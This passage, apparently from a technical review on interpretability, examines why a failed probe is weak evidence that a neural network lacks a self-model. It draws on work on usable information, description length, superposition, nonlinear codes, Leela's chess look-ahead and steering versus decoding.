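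They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations. The theorem has exceptions. Two tokens with identical embeddings would be indistinguishable, and rounding can make different activations identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

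If a network always gives its most probable answer, the question determines whether that answer will be correct. The theorem then implies that the network's activations at the end of the question contain complete information about whether it will answer correctly. So do the activations of any other decoder-only transformer given the same question, even an untrained one. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a network that represents its own competence from one that does not. Authorship is different because two writers could have produced the same text, so the activations contain only as much information about the author as the text and its context do.

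Pimentel and colleagues' experiments produced what looks like a false negative. They estimated how much information about parts of speech is in the activations of BERT, a language model, and in fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They assumed that BERT's activations determine the word, and therefore its fastText vector. If so, the activations must contain at least as much of this information as the vectors. But in six of eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was lower. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, although the researchers had trained 50 probes of different sizes and picked the best. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of learning the right function from a limited training set.

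How much information researchers can recover from a network's activations depends on how much effort they put in. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer by searching for tokens that reproduce the activations. They recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly with one search budget and 97.5% with a larger one, although the activations contained the same information both times.

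*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the general rule that a probe can show a distinction is absent only if it preserves all the information in the representation. In a decoder-only transformer, such a probe would tell all inputs apart, so it would never find a distinction absent. For any property that the input determines, "the network does not represent it" can therefore only mean that a certain class of decoders, trained on a certain amount of data, cannot decode it.

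### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of decoders. Their motivating example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of probes, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains after the best probe in the class has read the activations is

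$$\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[h](y)\right],$$

where $f[h](y)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. $\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity for probes that do not see the activations. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

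A negative result then means that no probe in $\mathcal{V}$ predicts the label better than the best constant guess. For example, disc colour in Othello is the exclusive-or of ownership and turn. If a probe sees only those two features, and their four combinations are equally common, the usable information about colour is zero for linear probes and one bit for MLP probes. Computation can also create usable information. If a later layer stored the exclusive-or in a single activation, a linear probe could read the colour there, although the layer would contain no more information in the ordinary sense.

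Unlike mutual information, usable information has an upper limit that researchers can estimate from data. With $N$ examples and probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate is wrong by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$\mathfrak{R}_N$ grows with the complexity of the class, and $B$ limits how confident a probe may be. The guarantee is loose in practice. With $B = 5$, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.27 nats, while the total uncertainty about an evenly split two-way label is only 0.69 nats. A million examples reduce the term to 0.027 nats. Because of the first term, a stronger class of probes needs more data before its failure provides much evidence. The guarantee also assumes that researchers have found the best probe in the class, which they can do for linear probes but rarely for MLPs.

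In theory, enlarging the class of probes can only lower the remaining uncertainty, but the probe that researchers actually train may do worse. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored only 0.560 on one group of transformers, and an MLP probe scored 0.525 on the same activations. The researchers reasonably concluded that restricting the probe to be linear did not cause the low score, but a larger MLP or more data might have done better.

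Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, include the amount of data in the definition. They measure how much the activations help a learner that has seen $N$ labelled examples:

$$I_\theta(h \to Y \mid d_N) = \mathrm{Ent}_\theta(Y \mid d_N) - \mathrm{Ent}_\theta(Y \mid h, d_N)$$

Both terms are the learner's average loss on new data, without and with the activations. The measure can be negative, because a learner with few examples may overfit. In their experiments with very little data, BERT's activations made predictions worse than using the label frequencies alone. With more data, the measure approaches usable information, or mutual information if the learner's class contains the true relationship. A negative result at $N$ examples means only that the activations do not help the learner with that much data. Labels about the self are often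 hard to collect, so many failed searches may show no more than this.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how accurately a probe reads a property and how hard the property is to read. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations predict the labels, she can send a short message, but Bob also needs the probe, so the bits needed to describe it count toward the total.

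In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without compression. Both of them train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} C_j$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $C_j$ is the number of bits that block $j$ takes with a probe trained on all the blocks before it. Each label in the block costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave to it. A property that a probe can learn from few examples gives a short code. In the variational code, Alice does pay for the probe:

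$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[C(\theta)\right]$$

The first term is the length of the code for the probe's weights, measured by how far their distribution after training, $\beta$, is from the one agreed in advance, $\alpha$. The second is the length $C(\theta)$ of the code for all the labels once Bob has a probe with weights $\theta$, averaged over $\theta$ drawn from $\beta$.

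Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the variational code was 85 kilobits long for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267. Of ten probe designs tested on that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real ones.

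A negative result here means that sending the labels with the help of the activations takes at least as many bits as using label frequencies alone. This may be because the activations don't encode the property or because learning to extract it takes too many bits. Suppose Alice has 10,000 evenly split binary labels, and any probe needs 20,000 examples before it finds the property. The online code will be about 10,000 bits long, as it would be if the property were absent. Description length is therefore a good check on claims that a property is present, but it makes absence easier to claim. Researchers reporting a negative result should publish the probe's loss on each block as well as the total. If the loss is still falling on the last block, the search ended too early.

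### Linear probes on random features

Linear probes can also be more powerful than they seem. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) drew random pairs of numbers, converted them into 256 wavy features, and passed these through a small network with random weights. A linear probe recovered the original pair almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. A wide enough layer of random features contains enough different curves for a weighted sum of them to approximate almost any smooth function of the input.

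A successful linear probe is therefore weak evidence that training produced a representation. A failed one is strong evidence against it only when the label is a smooth function of a few input quantities. The Othello board is a complicated function of a long list of moves, and linear probes on untrained Othello networks did badly. Self-labels are unlikely to be simpler than the board. A poorly chosen penalty on a probe's weights can also halve its score. Kutluozen and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of an untrained vision transformer to locate people and animals in drawings. The probes explained 33% of the variance with a fixed penalty and 66% with a tuned one.

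To distinguish learned structure from rich random features, Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the prediction. They ask how much of the variation in the activations a linear function of the property $z$ can explain:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - W_{\text{rev}}\, z - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathbb{E}h \rVert^2}$$

In the wide random network, the ordinary probe was nearly perfect, but the reverse score was about 0.2. The reverse score was 0.99 in a network trained to report the two numbers, with a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 in one trained without the penalty, although ordinary probes read both trained networks equally well.

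A low reverse score isn't evidence that a self-model is absent, though. A language model's activations vary with everything in its input, and a self-model could easily account for only a tiny part of that variation. Kutluozen and colleagues also warn that a property encoded faithfully along a curve gets a low score. For example, if a network stored a quantity between 0 and 1 as a position on a full circle, the circle would represent it without loss almost everywhere, but a straight line fitted to it would explain well under half of the variation. Their test can identify a property that dominates the activations in a linear form, but it can't rule out one that is encoded along a curve or accounts for little of the variation.

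### Nuisance features

Strong probes can also fail because they have learned something other than the target property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) calls an attribute a nuisance if it differs from the target property but may be correlated with it. Suppose the target $T$ and the nuisance $N$ are each 0 or 1, and two probes give the scores $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + \tfrac{1}{2}N$. Both rank every example with $T = 1$ above every example with $T = 0$, so both look perfect when judged by ranking, but only $s_2$ changes when $N$ changes and $T$ stays fixed.

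Klein trained many linear probes on the activations of two language models, then edited the input text to change only a property the probes were meant to ignore. One group of probes distinguished biographies of surgeons from those of nurses. In their training data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. On one model, 65 probes were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best. Changing the gender of a biography's subject moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between a typical surgeon's score and a typical nurse's, depending on the probe. When Klein removed the correlation between gender and profession from the training data, most of the systematic effect disappeared.

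Another of Klein's nuisances, whether a product review uses words such as "I" and "my", is especially relevant to self-models. In ordinary reviews, these words are unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the product. But when Klein selected training data in which the two were correlated, the probes for negative reviews picked up first-person wording at least as much as negation. First-person wording, the assistant's role and the chat format are all likely nuisances for a self-model probe, and they tend to occur together in ordinary conversations.

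Researchers usually worry that nuisances will cause false positives, but they can also cause false negatives, as in Jayabahu's experiment with allies and rivals. This can happen even when the correlation in the training data is imperfect. Klein trained probes to tell whether a restaurant review praised the service, using data in which opinions of the service and the food usually agreed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best probe on one model scored 0.966. On reviews where the two opinions differed, the probes that had been nearly as accurate scored between 0.44 and 0.69. The same confusion of features also misleads researchers who use probes to remove a concept from a network.

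Klein studied only linear probes, so it is unclear whether stronger ones are more vulnerable. Hewitt and Liang have some evidence that they are. Their MLP probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, an error the linear probe made much less often. They suggest that the MLP could combine two clues, that the word is a name and that it looks plural. Balanced training data is therefore even more important when a strong probe is used to support a claim of absence than when a weak one is.

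Klein also tried choosing among standard probes by their score on examples where target and nuisance disagreed, instead of by overall accuracy. This made the chosen probes less sensitive to the nuisance wherever they had been sensitive before, and lowered their average accuracy score by at most 0.012. The method requires researchers to name and label the nuisance, so it does not protect against one they have not thought of.

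### Controls that a negative result should report

Some familiar controls serve a different purpose when the result is negative. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with classifiers that see only short strings of characters from the input text. A probe on the activations has to beat such a classifier to support a claim of presence, but when the claim is absence, the comparison can reveal a bad probe. If the activations preserve the input, and a classifier trained on the text predicts the label better than the probe does, then the probe has missed information in the activations. Garg's classifiers revealed this failure in a linear probe for disc colour in Othello.

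A report that a network lacks a self-model should therefore include at least the following:

| What to report | What it could reveal about the failure |
|---|---|
| Scores for constant guessing, an untrained copy and a classifier on the raw input | The probe misses information that the input contains |
| A learnable control task on the same activations | The probe is too small or the training code is faulty |
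| A label that combines two readable features | The probe cannot learn the kind of function that the self-label may need |
| Linear and MLP probes at every layer, with tuned penalties | The result depends on one layer, class of probe or setting |
| Scores at increasing amounts of training data | The probe was still improving when the data ran out |
| Scores where the self-label and each named nuisance disagree | The probe has learned the nuisance |

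Researchers should also run the whole procedure on a positive control, a network known to contain the representation, and calculate the smallest effect they could have detected. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study in sound and emotion research, describes an analysis that found no effect. The analysis passed its positive controls, but its 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

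## Could a self-model be stored in a form the probe cannot read?

A team can choose a good label, run every control and still miss a self-model because the network stores it in a form that the probe cannot read. Linear probes missed disc colour in an Othello network because the network stored it as the exclusive-or of two other features. Networks can also pack many features into few dimensions, lay a feature out along a curve, spread it over several places, or compute it only on certain inputs. A suitable probe exists for most of these forms, but the team has to suspect the form before it can choose the probe. This can take a lot of work. Researchers looking for future moves in the chess network Leela first had to work out which positions to use and where on the board to look, and then copied the form of their probe from one of the network's own components.

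### Many features in few dimensions

A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, an arrangement researchers call superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but said it was very unclear how far their findings would carry over to real networks.

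Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give a very small example. Two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and they share a single activation:

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers both features: $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ gives $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ gives $f_2$. It makes a mistake only when both features are on and cancel out. The share of each feature's variance that it leaves unexplained is

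$$\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is about 1% if each feature is on 1% of the time. A purely linear readout never explains more than half of the variance, however rare the features are.

This example is less of a problem for linear probes that classify. They effectively apply a threshold to the weighted sum, and the rule "$f_1$ is on if $h$ is above one half" also fails only when both features are on. Combined interference from many features is a bigger problem for them. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, features point in random directions, and 100 features are on at once with strength 1. A readout along one feature's direction then picks up noise from the others, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$. Another feature of strength 1 would be easy to detect. But if a self-related feature had a strength of only 0.2 and were on half the time, the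 best threshold would classify only about 74% of inputs correctly.

A nonlinear decoder can do better than a linear one by working out which other features are on and subtracting them. Shi and colleagues review theoretical results showing that a single linear map can recover every combination of $k$ active features only if the layer's width grows almost as fast as $k^2$. For a decoder that looks for the explanation with the fewest active features, the width needs to grow only as fast as $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. These results are for recovering all the features at once, so they overstate the difficulty of recovering only one.

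An MLP probe can learn some of this subtraction if it has enough data. Another common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Finding no self-model among those directions would be weak evidence that none exists. According to the survey, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

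### Curves and magnitudes

Some features take more than one dimension to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) shows that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

The circle of days lies in a flat plane within the activations, and a linear probe can read some labels from it but not others. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a linear probe confined to the plane can only separate one unbroken arc, such as Saturday and Sunday, from the rest. If the label is "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", the probe can classify at most five of the seven days correctly, even though the position on the circle determines the day exactly. An MLP probe can combine several lines and classify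 all seven correctly. In a real model the days also differ outside the plane, so a linear probe on all the activations would probably do better.

A probe designed around a particular curve can also miss information stored elsewhere in the activations. Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early or late time of day shifted a weekday's representation towards that of its neighbour, which suggested that the circle recorded time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the days behave more like seven separate states. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved a day about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activations along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. The model represented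 the time of day along an axis almost at right angles to the circle, and in these prompts that axis carried more variation than any other. A team that tried to read the time from the circle could have concluded that the model barely represented it.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a single state forward, to repeat sequences. The smallest networks distinguished items by size instead of direction, storing each at its own order of magnitude, somewhat as the number 4.73 stores three digits. Such a number completely determines its last digit, but if all digits are equally common, a linear function of the number explains only about 0.01% of the variation in that digit. Csordás and colleagues read the items by learning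 the scale used for each position. A general MLP probe would need very precise weights to do the same. Larger networks had linear representations, so this kind of code may be less of a concern in large language models.

### Content split across positions, layers and time

Suppose that a conversation has two speakers, A and B, and that a language model stores which of them it is at one token and which of them wrote a certain passage at another. Suppose also that neither token holds anything else, and that all four combinations are equally common:

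| The model is | The writer is | The model wrote the passage |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | yes |
| A | B | no |
| B | A | no |
| B | B | yes |

A probe on the first token knows which speaker the model is, but "yes" and "no" remain equally likely, so it scores 50%. A probe on the second token also scores 50%. Making either probe larger does not help, because the missing information is somewhere else. If we write A as 0 and B as 1, and call the two bits $a$ and $b$, an MLP probe on both tokens can compute

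$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

which is 1 when the bits match and 0 when they differ, so it scores 100%. A linear probe trained on both tokens stays at 50%, for the same reason as with disc colour in Othello.

As in comparisons across networks, the MLP probe may have produced the answer by combining information that the model never combines. Only an intervention can show whether the model combines it.

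The search becomes harder with more pieces. If the variable depended on whether an even number of 20 random bits were 1, a probe on any 19 of them would still score 50%. More generally, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a fairly small network can compute functions that no probe could learn from a feasible number of samples.

A simpler mismatch between what a network uses and what a probe can read occurs in networks that count objects in images. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token. In the early layers, replacing the activations of patches that contain objects changes the network's answer, but linear probes on those patches cannot read the total accurately. Each patch probably records only what is in its own part of the image, so a probe that added up evidence from all the patches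 might recover the count. In the last layers, probes can read the count even from background patches, but the network no longer seems to use the count in those patches to produce its answer.

A representation split across layers is usually easier to deal with, because a probe after a late layer can also read what earlier layers added, unless something has cancelled it. A team is more likely to miss part of the representation if it probes each component's output separately. In systems that write long texts or keep a state between steps, a representation may also be split across time. Part of it may lie in the activations for an earlier sentence, so the probe needs recordings from both moments.

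Even a linear code can escape a linear probe if it ties content to a role. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that a plain sum of concepts cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. They propose that networks multiply a vector for each item, $f_i$, by a vector for its role, $r_i$, and add up the products. To recover the item in role $j$, one multiplies the sum by a vector $u_j$ that gives 1 with $r_j$ and 0 with every other role:

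$$\left(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\right) u_j = \sum_i f_i \,(r_i^\top u_j) = f_j$$

This is a linear operation, so a linear probe can learn it. For simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", sums of this kind explained more than 60% of the variation in the activations of three large language models. If a model represents itself this way, a probe trained on conversations in which the model is the speaker will learn the vector for that role and miss the model in other roles, such as the subject of a news story. As with probes for authorship, the remedy is to include every relevant role in the training data.

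### Content present only on some inputs

A network may compute a self-model only when it is useful. Suppose that a probe can read a self-related yes-or-no label perfectly on 1% of inputs and not at all on the others. Its accuracy on a random sample will be

$$0.99 \times 50\% + 0.01 \times 100\% = 50.5\%.$$

With 1,000 test inputs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so nobody would notice a difference of half a point. It would take about 40,000 inputs for half a point to equal two standard errors. Training such a probe would also be difficult, since 99% of the examples would be uninformative.

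A network may form a self-model only on inputs where it needs one, and even a more powerful probe would miss it on other inputs. Researchers therefore need a theory of when a self-model would help, so that they can choose inputs that require it. For a language model, this might be when it has to predict the effect of its own answer or continue a plan it began earlier.

### Does the transformer favour linear codes?

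Linear probes succeed more often than these examples might suggest. Many researchers accept some form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak version, which covers only some. The weak version is compatible with any failed probe. If the strong version were true, a failed linear probe would be much better evidence that a feature is absent, but the survey lists the circular and magnitude codes among the counterexamples.

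Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a transformer's design leads it to represent features linearly. A standard transformer multiplies its final activations by a matrix to produce its output, and attention also uses matrices to copy information between tokens. If such a step reads a feature from the activations $h$, its result depends only on a weighted sum $w^\top h$, so all the information it uses about the feature must lie along the direction $w$ in every context.

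One test of the argument used a small transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear output step. In one kind of solution, the network was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations was about 20% accurate. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. The experiment supports the claim that linear output steps encourage linear codes, but it also shows that a linear probe can fail badly when a nonlinear component reads the activations.

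The theorem applies only to features that a linear step can decode, and a failed linear probe casts doubt on whether the self-model is such a feature. Every ordinary transformer also contains nonlinear MLPs between its linear steps. In the example with two speakers, the model could store the two bits as directions and combine them inside an MLP, so a probe at an earlier layer would not find the result. Attention also has a nonlinear part. It determines which tokens to copy from by multiplying the activations at one token by those at another, so it can use a relation between two tokens that a linear probe could not read at either one.

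If a self-model always shifted the probabilities of particular words in the same direction, the last layer would have to contain a linear trace of it for the output step to use it. A well-trained linear probe that found no such trace there, on inputs where those words mattered, would be fairly good evidence against this kind of self-model. It would be much weaker evidence against a self-model whose effects depended on context, with the same fact about the model making a word more likely in one conversation and less likely in another.

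Other evidence is mixed. Language models sometimes have linear codes even for exclusive-ors that they have no obvious reason to compute, which makes linear probes more sensitive than the Othello case suggests. But Lee and colleagues describe studies in which linear codes for a relation tended to form when the related items often appeared together in the training data. Models represented the relation between countries and capitals linearly, but not the relation between companies and their chief executives, even though they had learned both well. A new model's training data may contain little about that particular model, so there is no strong reason to expect it to represent facts about itself linearly. The survey recommends testing a claim about linear codes for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. By that standard, the success of linear probes for other features is weak evidence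 that a linear probe would detect a self-model if there were one.

### How researchers found Leela's future moves

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's 15-layer transformer, which has a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each token. Their probe had to predict the third move. They count each side's turn as a move, so this is Leela's next move after the opponent's reply.

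They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of the player's winning moves a probability above 10%, because simple pattern recognition might be enough to solve it. They kept the remaining puzzles only if Leela gave each of the player's winning moves at least 50%, and the smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was predictable. This left 22,500 puzzles, which they used to train and test the probe.

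They then guessed that Leela might store a future move at the squares where the piece starts and lands, because its final score for a move depends only on the activations at those squares. To test this, they used activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input. The other input was almost the same position, with one piece added, removed or moved so that Leela no longer rated the winning move highly but the smaller network's choice hardly changed.

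At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move. These largest effects averaged 0.55.

Next they patched attention heads, the components that move information between squares. One of the 360 heads, in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It often moved information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, where Leela used it to choose its immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the single attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5.

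An attention head scores a pair of squares by passing their activations through two matrices and multiplying the results. Jenner and colleagues gave their probe the same form:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) \propto \exp\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1}\right)$$

Here $t_1$ is the landing square of the first move, which can be read from Leela's output, $t_3$ is the landing square of the third move, and $y$ is any of the 64 squares. The probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$. It is called bilinear because it is linear in the activations at each of the two squares separately. It scored 92%, against 15% on an untrained copy of Leela, and did best after layer 12.

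### Choices that could have hidden the look-ahead

Other reasonable choices of puzzles could have produced a negative result. Jenner and colleagues note that no probe could have predicted the third move well if the opponent's reply had been unpredictable, because the third move would have depended on that reply. They did not report results for all 900,000 puzzles, but the effects would probably have been weaker, because the smaller network could solve many of these puzzles and Leela may not need to look ahead in them.

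Their own data support this. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the originals, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the remaining puzzles, where the reply lands on a different square, the effects were generally much weaker, and removing the important attention weight had less effect than removing all the head's other weights together. A team that studied only these puzzles might have dismissed that head as unimportant.

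The guess about landing squares mattered too, because Cruz later found that the squares where pieces start had a negligible effect. A team that patched only those squares would probably have concluded that Leela did not look ahead. The choice of layer also mattered. The probe's accuracy mostly increased up to layer 12, and Cruz found that it dropped sharply at the last layer.

Jenner and colleagues do not report results for an ordinary linear probe, so we can only infer whether one would have failed. A linear probe on all the squares together would have about 3.1 million weights, against about 49,000 for the first step of the bilinear probe, and it would have to learn the code separately for each square from fewer than 16,000 training puzzles. A linear probe on the landing square of the first move could succeed only if Leela had already copied the answer there. Either probe could have scored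 poorly even while Leela was using its representation of the third move. The bilinear probe, however, worked about equally well when Jenner and colleagues tried matrices of other sizes and different training settings.

They also had advantages that researchers looking for a self-model in a language model would lack. Chess puzzles have known solutions, and the squares of the board are natural places to look for information about each move. A language model has no equivalent place to look for information about its own next answer, and usually no one knows in advance which inputs would make it use any self-model it has.

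Cruz extended the search to later moves by grouping puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The seventh move, counting both sides, was harder to find, and the probe's accuracy for it was low, though still higher than for an untrained network. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the landing square of the first move. In some other groups, no single head had a strong effect when patched, so a search limited to those groups could have missed the mechanism.

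Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the later part of the line following one move often made Leela more likely to choose the other move, which suggests that it considered both. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximate Leela's attention and MLP components with sparse replacements and also report parallel reasoning. If a network represents several possible futures at once, a probe trained to find a single intended move may mix them up.

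In Cruz's experiments, probes could also read the opponent's moves, although patching the squares of those moves showed no significant direct effect. Cruz acknowledges that the methods may miss effects spread over several components and cannot show whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

### When Leela looks ahead but plays the wrong move

Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that Leela gets wrong, because they had no reason to expect it to represent the winning line there. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied such failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They switched off Leela's later layers one by one to see which move it would have chosen at each stage. Using filters otherwise similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move was Leela's top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the end.

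In these puzzles Leela still seemed to look ahead. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, and bilinear probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solves. To test whether the look-ahead had contributed to the solutions that Leela then lost, Sandmann and colleagues took puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. The winning move dropped from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles when they removed the single attention weight that carries information from the third move back to the first.

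Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, but Leela played a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solution. When they steered the activations against this preference, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This fits their explanation, but winning moves in puzzles tend to be aggressive, so making Leela more aggressive could help even where it had not found the solution. In a separate set of puzzles, the same steering also led Leela to solve 34.4% of those it had not solved at any layer.

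Anyone who judged Leela only by its moves would have concluded that it had not seen these wins, although almost half of the lines end in checkmate. A language model may likewise represent information about itself that it never acts on. Using such failures to train a probe could also mislead researchers. If they labelled the puzzles that Leela solves "look-ahead" and those it fails "no look-ahead", many puzzles in the second group would be mislabelled. The probe might then do badly because Leela looks ahead in both groups, and the researchers could mistake this for evidence that it never looks ahead.

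## Which causal tests must follow a failed probe?

Whether a probe can read some piece of information and whether the network uses it are separate questions. To answer the second, researchers have to change the activations, as they did with the Othello network and with Leela. Together the two questions give four cases:

| | The network uses it | The network does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **A probe can read it** | "Mine" in the Othello network | The number of objects, in late background patches of a vision transformer |
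| **A probe cannot read it** | The Othello board, for linear probes trained on black and white | The only case that supports absence |

A failed probe rules out a self-model that its class of probes can read. To claim that the network lacks a self-model, a team must also rule out one that the network uses but the probe cannot read.

### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with decoding in six language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 12 small tasks such as naming a country's capital or the first letter of a word. For each task, Nadaf averaged the activations at the last token of prompts that contained worked examples, then subtracted the average for prompts without examples. The difference is called a function vector. Adding a multiple of it to the activations for a prompt without examples often made the model do the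 task.

To test decoding, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to the activations after each earlier layer. The lens has no weights to train, so it cannot learn the task by itself. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if its first token was among the lens's top ten. A task passed a test on a given model if the success rate was above 10%. Of the 72 pairs of task and model, 58 passed both the decoding and steering tests, three passed only the decoding test and one passed neither. In the other ten, steering worked although the lens could not read the answer at any layer. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens found it at most 5.6% of the time.

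Nadaf then trained MLP probes on the same activations, with a control task for each. The probes made five of the ten pairs readable. The clearest case was the first letter of a word in a version of Gemma 2 9B, where the success rate rose from 8% with the lens to 91% with the probe, compared with 35% on the control task. The other five pairs stayed unreadable, and Nadaf considers them the strongest evidence that models can be steerable without being decodable.

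These five pairs are weaker evidence than they seem. Three come from the object-colour task, which has only about eight possible answers. Since a probe gets credit if the right colour is among its ten best guesses, it can score close to 100% by listing every colour. The control probes scored 88% to 99%, so the real probes had little room to do better. A fourth pair comes from the task of identifying a word's first letter in Llama, where the probe scored 33% and the control 31%. Both scores are below the 38% that ten guesses would get if all 26 letters were equally common.

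The last pair is synonyms in Mistral 7B, where the probe scored 5%. But the same kind of probe scored 0% on past tenses in that model, although the lens decoded the answer every time, so the past tenses are in effect a positive control that the probe failed. That probe had trained on only about 70 words, and most of the answers it needed for new words had probably never appeared in its training data.

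The decoders may also have tested for the wrong content. They read activations from prompts without steering, when the model may not have been computing the answer. In Mistral, steering raised the lens's success rate on colours from 1% to 92%, so the answer became readable once the model was doing the task. Nadaf interprets function vectors as instructions. Applied to the vectors themselves, the lens produced meaningless word fragments, even for tasks where steering was more than 90% accurate. If the vector encodes "name the capital", a decoder that tests for "Paris" will not find it. A linear probe for the instruction would probably have succeeded, because the vector is the difference between average activations with and without the examples.

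In Llama, capitals stayed almost unreadable even after steering, at 8%. The scoring may partly explain this. Steering counted as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens result counted only if the capital appeared in the next one. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token. Most of the right answers must therefore have started later, or the two tests must have split the names into tokens differently.

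A self-model could also work like an instruction. A probe for the statement "I wrote this" could then fail even though the network still treats certain messages as its own.

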